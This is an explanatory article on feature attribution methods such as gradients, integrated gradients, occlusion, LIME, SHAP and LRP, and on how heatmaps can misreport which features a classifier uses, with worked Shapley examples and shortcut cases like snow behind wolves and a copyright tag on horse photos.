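# Spurious correlations and feature attribution: when heatmaps highlight what a classifier does not use

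## What an attribution map claims, and how it can be wrong

Feature attribution methods are used to explain a machine learning model's output for a particular input. They give each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for its importance to that output. An attribution map, also called a heatmap or saliency map, shows these scores as colours over the image or text. Engineers use these maps to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence, and in particular to look for spurious features, which predict the label in a dataset but have no meaningful connection to the task.

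Attribution maps can be wrong. Some highlight a feature that has no effect on the model's output, and some leave out a feature that the output depends on.

### Classifiers and a running example

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers, the brightness of each pixel, and returns a score for each of several classes, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". A text classifier does the same with a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, for instance to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers of both kinds are now neural networks, functions with very many adjustable values. Training adjusts those values over many labelled examples until the scores agree with the labels. It does not specify which parts of the input the classifier should use. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) writes an attribution for a text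 as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), one for each token. For an image, the attribution is a grid of numbers.

Suppose a team trains a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A treats many seriously ill patients, and most of its X-rays show pneumonia. Its technicians put a small tag with the hospital's name in the corner of every image. Hospital B sees mainly outpatients, few of whom have pneumonia, and uses no tag. A network could score well on these images by using the lungs, the tag, or both.

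The example is invented, but the problem occurs in practice, and experimenters have planted such tags in real X-rays. *PadChest* (2019), a paper on a large collection of chest X-rays, describes a study of networks that predicted pneumonia partly from differences in disease rates between hospital systems. Those networks could also identify the hospital system, and even the department, from the image. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) describes a related problem that may exist at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so drains often appear in images with that label. A network may learn to detect the drain and then miss patients who have not yet received one.

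### Three relations between a feature and a label

The tag is correlated with the label in the data if tagged images are labeled "pneumonia" more often than untagged ones, which anyone can check by counting, without a model. The tag affects the model's output if adding or erasing it changes the score, and this may differ between two networks trained on the same images. Finally, a feature may be connected to the label in the world, as a cloudy patch in the lung is connected to pneumonia. We judge this from medical knowledge, and the tag has no such connection.

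An attribution map concerns only whether the feature changes the model's output. Once people know that, how they should judge the model depends on the other two relations.

| Feature in the X-ray | Goes with the label in the data | Connected to the label in the world | Correct map if the feature moves the output | Correct map if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patch in the lung | Yes | Yes | Highlights it; the model uses a real sign | Leaves it dark; the model overlooks a real sign |
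| Hospital tag | Yes | No | Highlights it; the model has a shortcut | Leaves it dark; the model is free of this shortcut |
| Real sign that by chance does not track the label in this sample | No | Yes | Highlights it | Leaves it dark |
| Scratches scattered at random | No | No | Highlights them; the model reacts to noise | Leaves them dark |

A feature can also correlate with the model's output without influencing it. Suppose a network uses only the lungs and interprets them accurately. Images with Hospital A's tag will still get higher scores on average because that hospital's patients are sicker, but erasing the tag from an image won't change its score. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* that an attribution method may highlight a feature solely because of such a correlation.

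### False alarms and misses

An attribution map can highlight a feature that the model does not use, which is a false alarm, or fail to highlight one that the model does use, which is a miss. One map can contain both errors. If the model uses only the tag and the map highlights only the lungs, the lungs are a false alarm and the tag is a miss.

Now suppose the network uses the tag and the map highlights it. The map is correct, but the network has a shortcut, meaning a spurious feature that a trained model relies on, and it will probably fail at a third hospital. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives a well-known text example, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The paper's method, LIME, gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either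 subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". If the classifier did depend on that word, LIME correctly highlighted it and exposed a defect in the classifier.

If a map highlights a tag that the classifier doesn't use, a team may spend weeks cleaning tags out of its data, or reject a sound classifier. If the map misses a tag that the classifier does use, the team may deploy that classifier at a hospital that has no tags. When a tag is highlighted, the team can't tell from the map alone whether the classifier relies on it or the attribution method is wrong. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) reported that every empirical test they could think of had this problem, so they turned to mathematical properties that any method should have.

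### How the methods compute their scores

Write f(x) for the score that a network gives to one class, say pneumonia, on the input x, and xᵢ for the value of pixel i. The oldest method in common use on deep networks is the input gradient:

Gradientᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient at pixel i is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) start from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight measures that pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the gradients. They interpret a large gradient to mean that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. The map shows the absolute value of each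 gradient.

However, a tiny change to an input can have a different effect from removing it, because a network's score can level off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a standard component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although resetting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. In the X-ray case, a tag could be so decisive that brightening it slightly makes no difference, and the gradient map would miss it.

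Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids the flat spot by adding up gradients along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of any signal, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For images the baseline is often a black picture, and for text an input of zeros. As α goes from 0 to 1, the picture brightens from black to the full X-ray, and the method measures how strongly the score responds to pixel i along the way. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output. With many pixels, the attributions likewise sum to the change in output, f(x) − f(x′). The method also gives zero to any variable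 on which the function does not depend. This guarantee offers only limited protection against false alarms, because a trained network's score is hardly ever perfectly constant in any pixel.

The baseline can also hide pixels that the network uses, because any pixel with the same value as the baseline gets zero attribution. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that when black is encoded as zero, a method that multiplies by pixel values can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

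Occlusion is the most direct of the methods:

Occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

Here x₋ᵢ is the input with part i covered or replaced. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest pattern detector in a late layer responded to text on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. So a network can detect a feature internally while its output depends mainly on something else.

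Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many copies of an image, each with different random noise added. The average looks cleaner than a raw gradient map, but they concede that the speckle in the raw map might accurately reflect what the network uses.

Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), passes gradients backwards through the network as usual but also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, so the result is not a true gradient.

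*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a coarse heatmap for one class from a late layer of an image network. That layer holds a stack of small grids, each marking where some pattern occurs. The method weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid's values, adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive values.

LIME makes many copies of an input with random words or image patches removed and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses that model's coefficients as the scores.

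*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores a feature by its average effect on the expected output as features become known one after another. Game theorists call this quantity the Shapley value.

These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders in which they can be switched on gives each a half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. Yet resetting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, so anyone who defines use by removal will count the zero for x₂ as a miss. The exact division of credit is partly a convention, but there is less room for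 convention at the extremes. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) observe in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that LIME and SHAP define attribution differently, but that either would give a plainly bad explanation if it highlighted features the model completely ignores.

### Intervention as the test of use

Occlusion is a simple kind of intervention. An intervention adds, removes or changes one feature of an input to see whether the prediction changes. Researchers usually treat it as the test of whether a model uses a feature, because it separates influence from correlation. Across a dataset, tagged X-rays may get higher scores because the patients are ill. But if erasing the tag from one X-ray and leaving the lungs alone changes the score, illness cannot explain the change.

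Zhou and colleagues describe how to test whether a classifier uses a timestamp on cancer X-rays by running it on pairs of images with and without the stamp and comparing the outputs. They add that this works only for artefacts someone has already thought of, and nobody can anticipate them all. Heatmaps appeal to practitioners largely because they seem not to require anyone to guess the artefact in advance.

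For text, researchers often change whole groups of words at once. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two standard scores. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls without the highlighted words, and a large fall counts in the map's favour. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when only the highlighted words remain, so a small fall is better. They also point out that calling a feature "important" always involves a comparison with some changed input, even when the explanation does not mention one.

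Changing the input can mislead, because the changed input may be unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this can matter in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They started with a network that had 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed, so the first network's accuracy fell largely because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

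Hooker and colleagues concluded that a fair test must retrain the network after each removal. Retraining controls for the strangeness of the altered images, but it means the test examines a different network from the original. Zhou and colleagues note that if the original network used one feature and the retrained network does equally well with another, the test will wrongly reject a correct attribution.

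Hase and colleagues frame the objection as a question about where a model's response to an input with replaced features comes from. They argue that, for a single trained model, the replacement clearly caused the drop in confidence, since nothing else changed. In their hypothetical example, a network is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and an explanation method replaces the word with a mask token. Because that token never occurred in training, the network's output for it depends on the network's random starting values and other accidents of its design, and so does every attribution computed from that output. They propose including masked examples in training, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets.

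This problem is more serious for some edits than others. Covering both lungs with a grey rectangle produces an image unlike any in the training data, whereas erasing Hospital A's tag produces one much like the training images from Hospital B.

Occlusion can also fail when features are redundant. Suppose Hospital A prints its name in one corner and its logo in another, and the network gives a high score if either is present. Erasing only one leaves the score high, so occlusion assigns zero to both, although the score depends entirely on the pair. Only erasing both at once reveals this dependence. Zhou and colleagues raise this case for a logical OR of two inputs. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) uses optimisation to construct inputs with two features that are each enough for the prediction, and argues that a good method should divide the credit equally between them.

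Equal credit is correct in that case because the model responds to both features. It would be wrong as a general rule for features that merely carry the same information. If the network uses the name and never the logo, the logo should get no credit, even if the two always appear together in the data. Giving it a share would create a false alarm. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) nevertheless proposes that perfectly redundant features should receive interchangeable scores, and notes that SHAP may break this rule.

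A change in the score after an unnatural edit is poor evidence that the model uses the edited feature in ordinary images. The model may also use a feature even if a single removal leaves the score unchanged.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Judging a map by eye does not work as a test, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) explains why. The paper separates faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Human judgement measures only plausibility, since a person who could tell whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and not need the map.

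A map's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help, because the nicer-looking maps go with correct answers, but none of the highlights would reflect how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on one to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

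When a classifier has learned a shortcut, judging a map by its plausibility can lead a user to reject a correct map and accept a wrong one. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026), which covers class activation maps (the family that includes Grad-CAM), describes a tumour classifier whose positive training images all have a small cross at the bottom. The network learns the cross, and a correct map highlights it. A user who expects to see the tumour may well call that map bad. The same user would presumably accept a map that highlighted the tumour, though it would wrongly indicate that the network uses the tumour and would hide the shortcut.

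A wrong map can also get a high automatic score. One popular score measures how much of the model's confidence remains after the image is multiplied by the map. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a map that highlights every pixel equally gets a perfect score, because it leaves the image unchanged. When they tried a nearly uniform map on 1,000 photographs, it scored about as well as real attribution methods.

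Ordinary data contains no independent record of what the model uses. Researchers can get closer to one by controlling the data. Domeniconi and colleagues drew geometric shapes on cluttered backgrounds, with the same range of backgrounds for every class, so that the background could not help with the classification. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy, and they took the shape to be what the networks used. Other researchers plant a feature, such as an artificial tag, whose position and relation to the label they know exactly. Even then, a network may ignore the tag and classify a chest X-ray by the lungs, so the researchers still have to establish that the network uses the tag before they can say a map is wrong for not highlighting it.

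## A two-feature model in which the error can be calculated

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores its second input, so any credit that an attribution method gives to x₂ is an error. When the two inputs are strongly correlated, one version of SHAP gives x₂ almost half the credit, while another version that differs only in how it removes a feature gives x₂ none.

### The Shapley value and two ways to remove a feature

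SHAP takes the Shapley value from game theory, where players join one at a time and each receives the amount by which the payoff rises on joining, averaged over every possible order. For a model, the players are the features, and the payoff v(S) is the expected output given only the features in the set S. With n features in all, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

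The sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Two features can join in only two orders, so the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½ [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({1})]

The credits always add up to v({1,2}) − v(∅), the gap between the model's output for this input and its average output.

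A trained model can't run with an input missing, so v(S) needs a rule for filling in the unknown features. The conditional version, which some papers call observational, averages over the values that tend to accompany the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional version, also called marginal, fixes the known features and draws the others from their usual distribution, as if the known features carried no information about them:

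v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Suppose S contains only the hospital tag in the X-ray example. The conditional version averages the score over X-rays that carry the tag, most of which show pneumonia. The interventional version in effect pastes the tag onto X-rays from both hospitals and averages the score over the resulting images.

### The calculation

Let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with correlation 0.9. The input to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1, for which the model returns 1. When two standard normal variables have correlation ρ, the expected value of one is ρ times the value of the other, so if x₂ = 1, the expected value of x₁ is 0.9.

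| Known features | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, the mean of x₁ | 0, the mean of x₁ |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.9, the mean of x₁ when x₂ = 1 | 0, the mean of x₁ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional credits are

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.9) = 0.55

φ₂ = ½ (0.9 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.45

and the interventional credits are

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1

φ₂ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

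All of x₂'s 0.45 comes from the order in which x₂ is added first. Learning that x₂ = 1 then raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9, because x₁ is probably high too. In the other order, x₁ is already known, so x₂ adds nothing.

For other values, the conditional credit of x₂ is ρx₂/2, regardless of x₁. With ρ = 0.9, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model returns 0, which is its average, yet the conditional version assigns a credit of 0.45 to x₂ and −0.45 to x₁. The two versions agree when ρ = 0.

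Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the same function with two binary inputs that are always equal. When both are 1, the unused input x₂ gets a conditional credit of ¼, half of the total. They explain that this is consistent with the Shapley property that a player who adds nothing receives nothing, because the property holds for the game v and not for the function f. In the conditional game, x₂ adds value when it is added first, even though f does not depend on it.

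The effect also occurs with real data. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) examines a linear diabetes prediction model that does not use 7 of its 10 variables. Conditional Shapley values still give credit to those variables.

### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, which is hard to compute, so they assumed independent features and approximated it with the interventional average. Other researchers then looked for better approximations of the conditional expectation. Janzing and colleagues objected that the interventional average was the right definition in the first place. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers that a program receives about it. Those numbers cause the program's output, regardless of how the features in the world affect one another. To find the effect of one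 number, one should therefore set it without changing the others.

They also ran experiments on linear models, where they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the average. Interventional values came closer to this target than conditional ones, both on simulated data and on smartphone sensor data. But the interventional formula returns exactly this target for a linear model, so the experiments can't show which version is right, only that the two can differ a lot.

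Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. Their first case is a bank that refuses loans. They trained a model on data from a lending site to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset the features to their averages one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster under the interventional ranking. An applicant who wants to change the bank's decision needs attributions that are true to the model, because changing a feature the model ignores won't affect the decision.

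Their other case is a search for genes that affect a drug response. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of those genes. Then they fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. Here the biologist cares about the data rather than the particular model. Even so, Chen and colleagues did about as well by applying interventional values to a different model, one that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

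Conditional credit for an unused feature might also help to detect bias. One model predicted five-year mortality without using body mass index, but the conditional version still gave the index credit because it correlates with the model's inputs. Race or sex could also get credit if a developer removed it from a model but left in close substitutes. Chen and colleagues concede that a plain correlation analysis can find such substitutes too.

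Whether a classifier uses a hospital tag is a question about the model, so the interventional version answers it better. Chen and colleagues also prefer the interventional version for most uses of attribution.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version that accounts for how the features cause one another. If x₂ causes x₁, then setting x₂ to 1 would raise x₁ to 0.9 on average, and x₂ would get 0.45 again. If x₁ causes x₂, then x₂ would get 0. The attribution therefore depends on the causal relation between the features as well as on f, which ignores x₂ in both cases.

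### The objection from unrealistic inputs

The interventional version shares a weakness with occlusion, which is that it runs the model on inputs that almost never occur. To compute v({2}), it holds x₂ at 1 and draws x₁ from its full distribution, so about 16% of the draws have x₁ below −1. In real data with x₂ = 1, fewer than one case in 100,000 has an x₁ that low.

This causes no problem for f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, because the formula is the same everywhere, but a trained network is not guaranteed to behave the same way everywhere. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as "dog". Blackening pixels would then distort the explanation of a real dog picture.

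A dishonest developer could exploit the weakness. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that rely solely on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, on realistic inputs. Researchers changed how these models behaved on unrealistic inputs until the interventional Shapley values gave the sensitive feature no credit.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) concludes that such failures are compelling evidence against interventional values. The dispute is still open. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional values, warns that interventional values can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. According to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), conditional values have "become standard". But whatever the failures of interventional values, conditional values still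 assign 0.45 to a feature the model does not use.

Independent features would remove the disagreement, but not every difficulty. For example, if a model outputs the product x₁x₂ and the inputs are independent with mean 0, knowing only one of them leaves the expected output at 0. Each input therefore gets half of the product, even if one is 100 and the other 0.01. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this kind of equal split and argues that a user can learn little from it about which change to the data would move the prediction most.

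### A feature that the model needs and the label does not

A model can also depend on a feature that is independent of the label. Let the label z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let d be noise independent of z. The model receives x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d. The rule x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly, although x₂ alone predicts the label no better than chance. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to remove the noise from another feature.

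Suppose the noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and consider a case with z = 1 and d = −3. The model receives x₁ = −2 and x₂ = −3 and correctly returns 1. For the interventional version, v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = −2, v({2}) = 3 and v({1,2}) = 1, so

φ₁ = ½ (−2 − 0) + ½ (1 − 3) = −2

φ₂ = ½ (3 − 0) + ½ (1 − (−2)) = 3

For the conditional version, knowing x₂ reveals the noise but not the label, so v({2}) = 0. Knowing that x₁ = −2 makes the label −1 more likely, and the expected label is tanh(−½), or about −0.46. This gives

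φ₁ = ½ (−0.46 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 0.27

φ₂ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − (−0.46)) = 0.73

Both versions give most of the positive credit to x₂, the feature that has nothing to do with the label. Resetting x₂ to its average of 0 changes the output from 1 to −2, which has the wrong sign. This confirms that the model uses x₂.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this example to warn brain researchers against taking large weights as a sign of brain activity. One recording channel might contain a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another only the heartbeat. The best linear classifier gives the channels weights of 1 and −1, even though the second contains no brain signal. In another example, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one, and including it raises the correlation between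 the classifier's output and the label from 0.83 to 0.92. Haufe and colleagues describe a surgeon who relies on such weights and cuts in the wrong place.

For linear models they prove that a unique correction turns weights into what they call activation patterns, which show where a signal appears in the data. With a single output s, the pattern for channel j is

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, s) / Var(s)

Here s = x₁ − x₂ = z, and the pattern is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Brain researchers use the correction, for example in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

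However, the correction describes the data. Applied to f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ with a correlation of 0.9, the same formula gives x₂ a score of 0.9, twice its credit under conditional Shapley values. A method that correctly shows that a suppressor has no link to the label can therefore wrongly suggest that the model uses a feature it ignores.

### Proofs and measurements for other methods

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, extend the example to noise that is only partly shared between the two features. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) If the noise in the features has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best linear rule has weights in the ratio

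w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

The suppressor drops out of the rule only when c = 0. For any other c, the paper shows that gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and both versions of SHAP all give the suppressor some importance. So does permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across examples and measures how much worse the model predicts.

A few methods, including activation patterns and a measure called FIRM, give the suppressor exactly zero. FIRM measures how much the model's expected output varies with a feature. In the worked example, the expected output is 0 for every value of x₂ (this is the v({2}) = 0 found above). These methods all use the statistics of the training data. The proofs cover only a linear problem with two features, and Wilming and colleagues leave interactions between features to later work.

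*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger test on generated images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. A classifier could therefore remove the distractor from the upper left by subtracting the upper right. Wilming and colleagues made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them.

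At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but methods including LIME, SHAP and permutation importance still highlighted the upper right corner. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LIME and permutation importance scored only about 0.6 at telling class-related pixels from the rest, while activation patterns scored close to 1.

The answer key for this test listed the pixels that were related to the class, whether or not the classifier used them, so a low score is not evidence that LIME misreported the classifier. Wilming and colleagues draw this distinction in the two-feature example, where only x₁ is related to the label but both features influence the model. They also grant that knowing which inputs influence a model may help with debugging.

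### The call for formal definitions

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, turn these results into a general criticism. They propose that a method should assign importance only to features that are statistically associated with the label, a requirement they call the statistical association property. Most popular methods lack this property, but the paper argues that people rely on it anyway, for instance when doctors check a heatmap against their medical knowledge.

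One of their examples is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who knows that age is irrelevant to the disease might reject a sound model after seeing age highlighted. Likewise, a hiring model with a large weight on sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another feature, and the attribution looks the same in both cases.

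Clark, Oliveira and colleagues make the point for images in *Feature salience* (2026). If a translucent watermark covers part of an animal, a network could use the watermark's visible pattern on the background to remove it from the part of the image showing the animal. A highlighted watermark might therefore be either a shortcut or a useful suppressor.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* recommends that researchers first find out what users want to know, define that problem formally, and then design methods and test them against known answers. The worked examples support this advice, because the correct credit for x₂ changed with the question. But the statistical association property is the wrong standard for judging whether a map shows what a model uses. A map that highlights x₂ correctly shows that the rule x₁ − x₂ uses x₂, and it is wrong only if someone reads it as showing which features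 are associated with the label.

Haufe and colleagues mention developers who want to remove unused inputs. A map that left x₂ dark could lead such a developer to delete it. Classifying by the sign of x₁ alone would reduce accuracy in the worked example from 100% to about 69%.

The paper does question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. In an equivalent example, it states that interventions on the suppressor would not affect the output. That is true if the noise itself changes, because x₁ and x₂ then move together and the effects cancel out. It is false if someone edits only the number that the program receives as x₂, which is the intervention Janzing and colleagues have in mind. Their opponents can reply that such an edit produces an input that never occurs, which is the earlier argument about unrealistic inputs.

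In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) try to add the missing causal knowledge to the Shapley value. They imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 points to diabetes in someone who ate nothing, but 100 units of carbohydrate would explain it without diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values therefore link a large breakfast to a lower chance of diabetes. This is correct for interpreting the test, but it would be absurd to advise patients to eat a large breakfast to avoid diabetes. Martin and Haufe's version sets the other features by intervention instead of observing them, and it gives breakfast no importance.

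Martin and Haufe also warn against judging each feature only by its own association with the label. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the label, although together they determine it. A method that satisfied the statistical association property would therefore give no importance to either coin.

This limits a suggestion by Wilming and colleagues, who propose highlighting only features that both influence the model and are associated with the label. Requiring both helps a team looking for shortcuts, because the map would keep a hospital tag that tracks pneumonia and leave out a pure suppressor, but it would also leave out the two coins.

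## Snow, watermarks and X-ray markers: shortcuts exposed with heatmaps

In the best-known cases of shortcuts in image classifiers, an attribution map highlighted snow, a copyright tag or a marker on an X-ray, and researchers concluded that the classifier relied on it. The evidence for that conclusion varies a lot by case.

### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to test whether LIME would help people notice what was wrong with it. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on features that Google's Inception network computed from the photographs. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

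The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky in snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw LIME's explanations of the same ten answers and responded again. Before the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow or the background as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow or the background.

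The experimenters knew about the shortcut because they had created it. The evidence that the classifier used snow is its pattern of answers on the 60 images, since the experimenters did not add snow to a photograph or remove it from one. That pattern is convincing, but it can't distinguish snow from any other light patch, and neither can a heatmap that highlights the background.

The study measured how well people understood the maps and did not test how often the maps were right. All the students saw explanations of a classifier that depended on the background. If LIME had wrongly highlighted snow for a sound classifier, the students might have lost trust in that classifier too.

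*LIMEtree* (2020) raises a technical doubt about the same husky picture. If LIME hides a patch by filling it with its average colour, snow becomes an off-white block that still looks like snow, so hiding it may barely change the output. On its own, this flaw would make LIME understate the importance of snow, but the fill colour affects the scores of all the patches. When all but one patch was filled with black, the classifier in *LIMEtree* still gave "Siberian husky" a probability of 59%. That classifier also had classes for chihuahuas and Eskimo dogs, so it was not the wolf detector, and the result can't show whether the wolf detector used snow.

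### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortcut that nobody had planted. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The paper compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns in several areas of the image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. They did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

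The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. This method starts with the classifier's output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) Rⱼ

The pixel scores therefore add up to the output. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had extended the method to Fisher vector classifiers.

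The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag because they came from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. The edits were small and the pictures still looked like ordinary photographs, so the usual worry about unnatural inputs hardly applies.

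Without these edits, the researchers would have had only a highlighted corner and a count showing that the tag was correlated with the label. They could have had the same evidence for a classifier that did not use the tag. The edits also confirmed that the neural network's heatmaps were right not to highlight the tag, because the network had access to it but did not use it.

### Grouping heatmaps automatically

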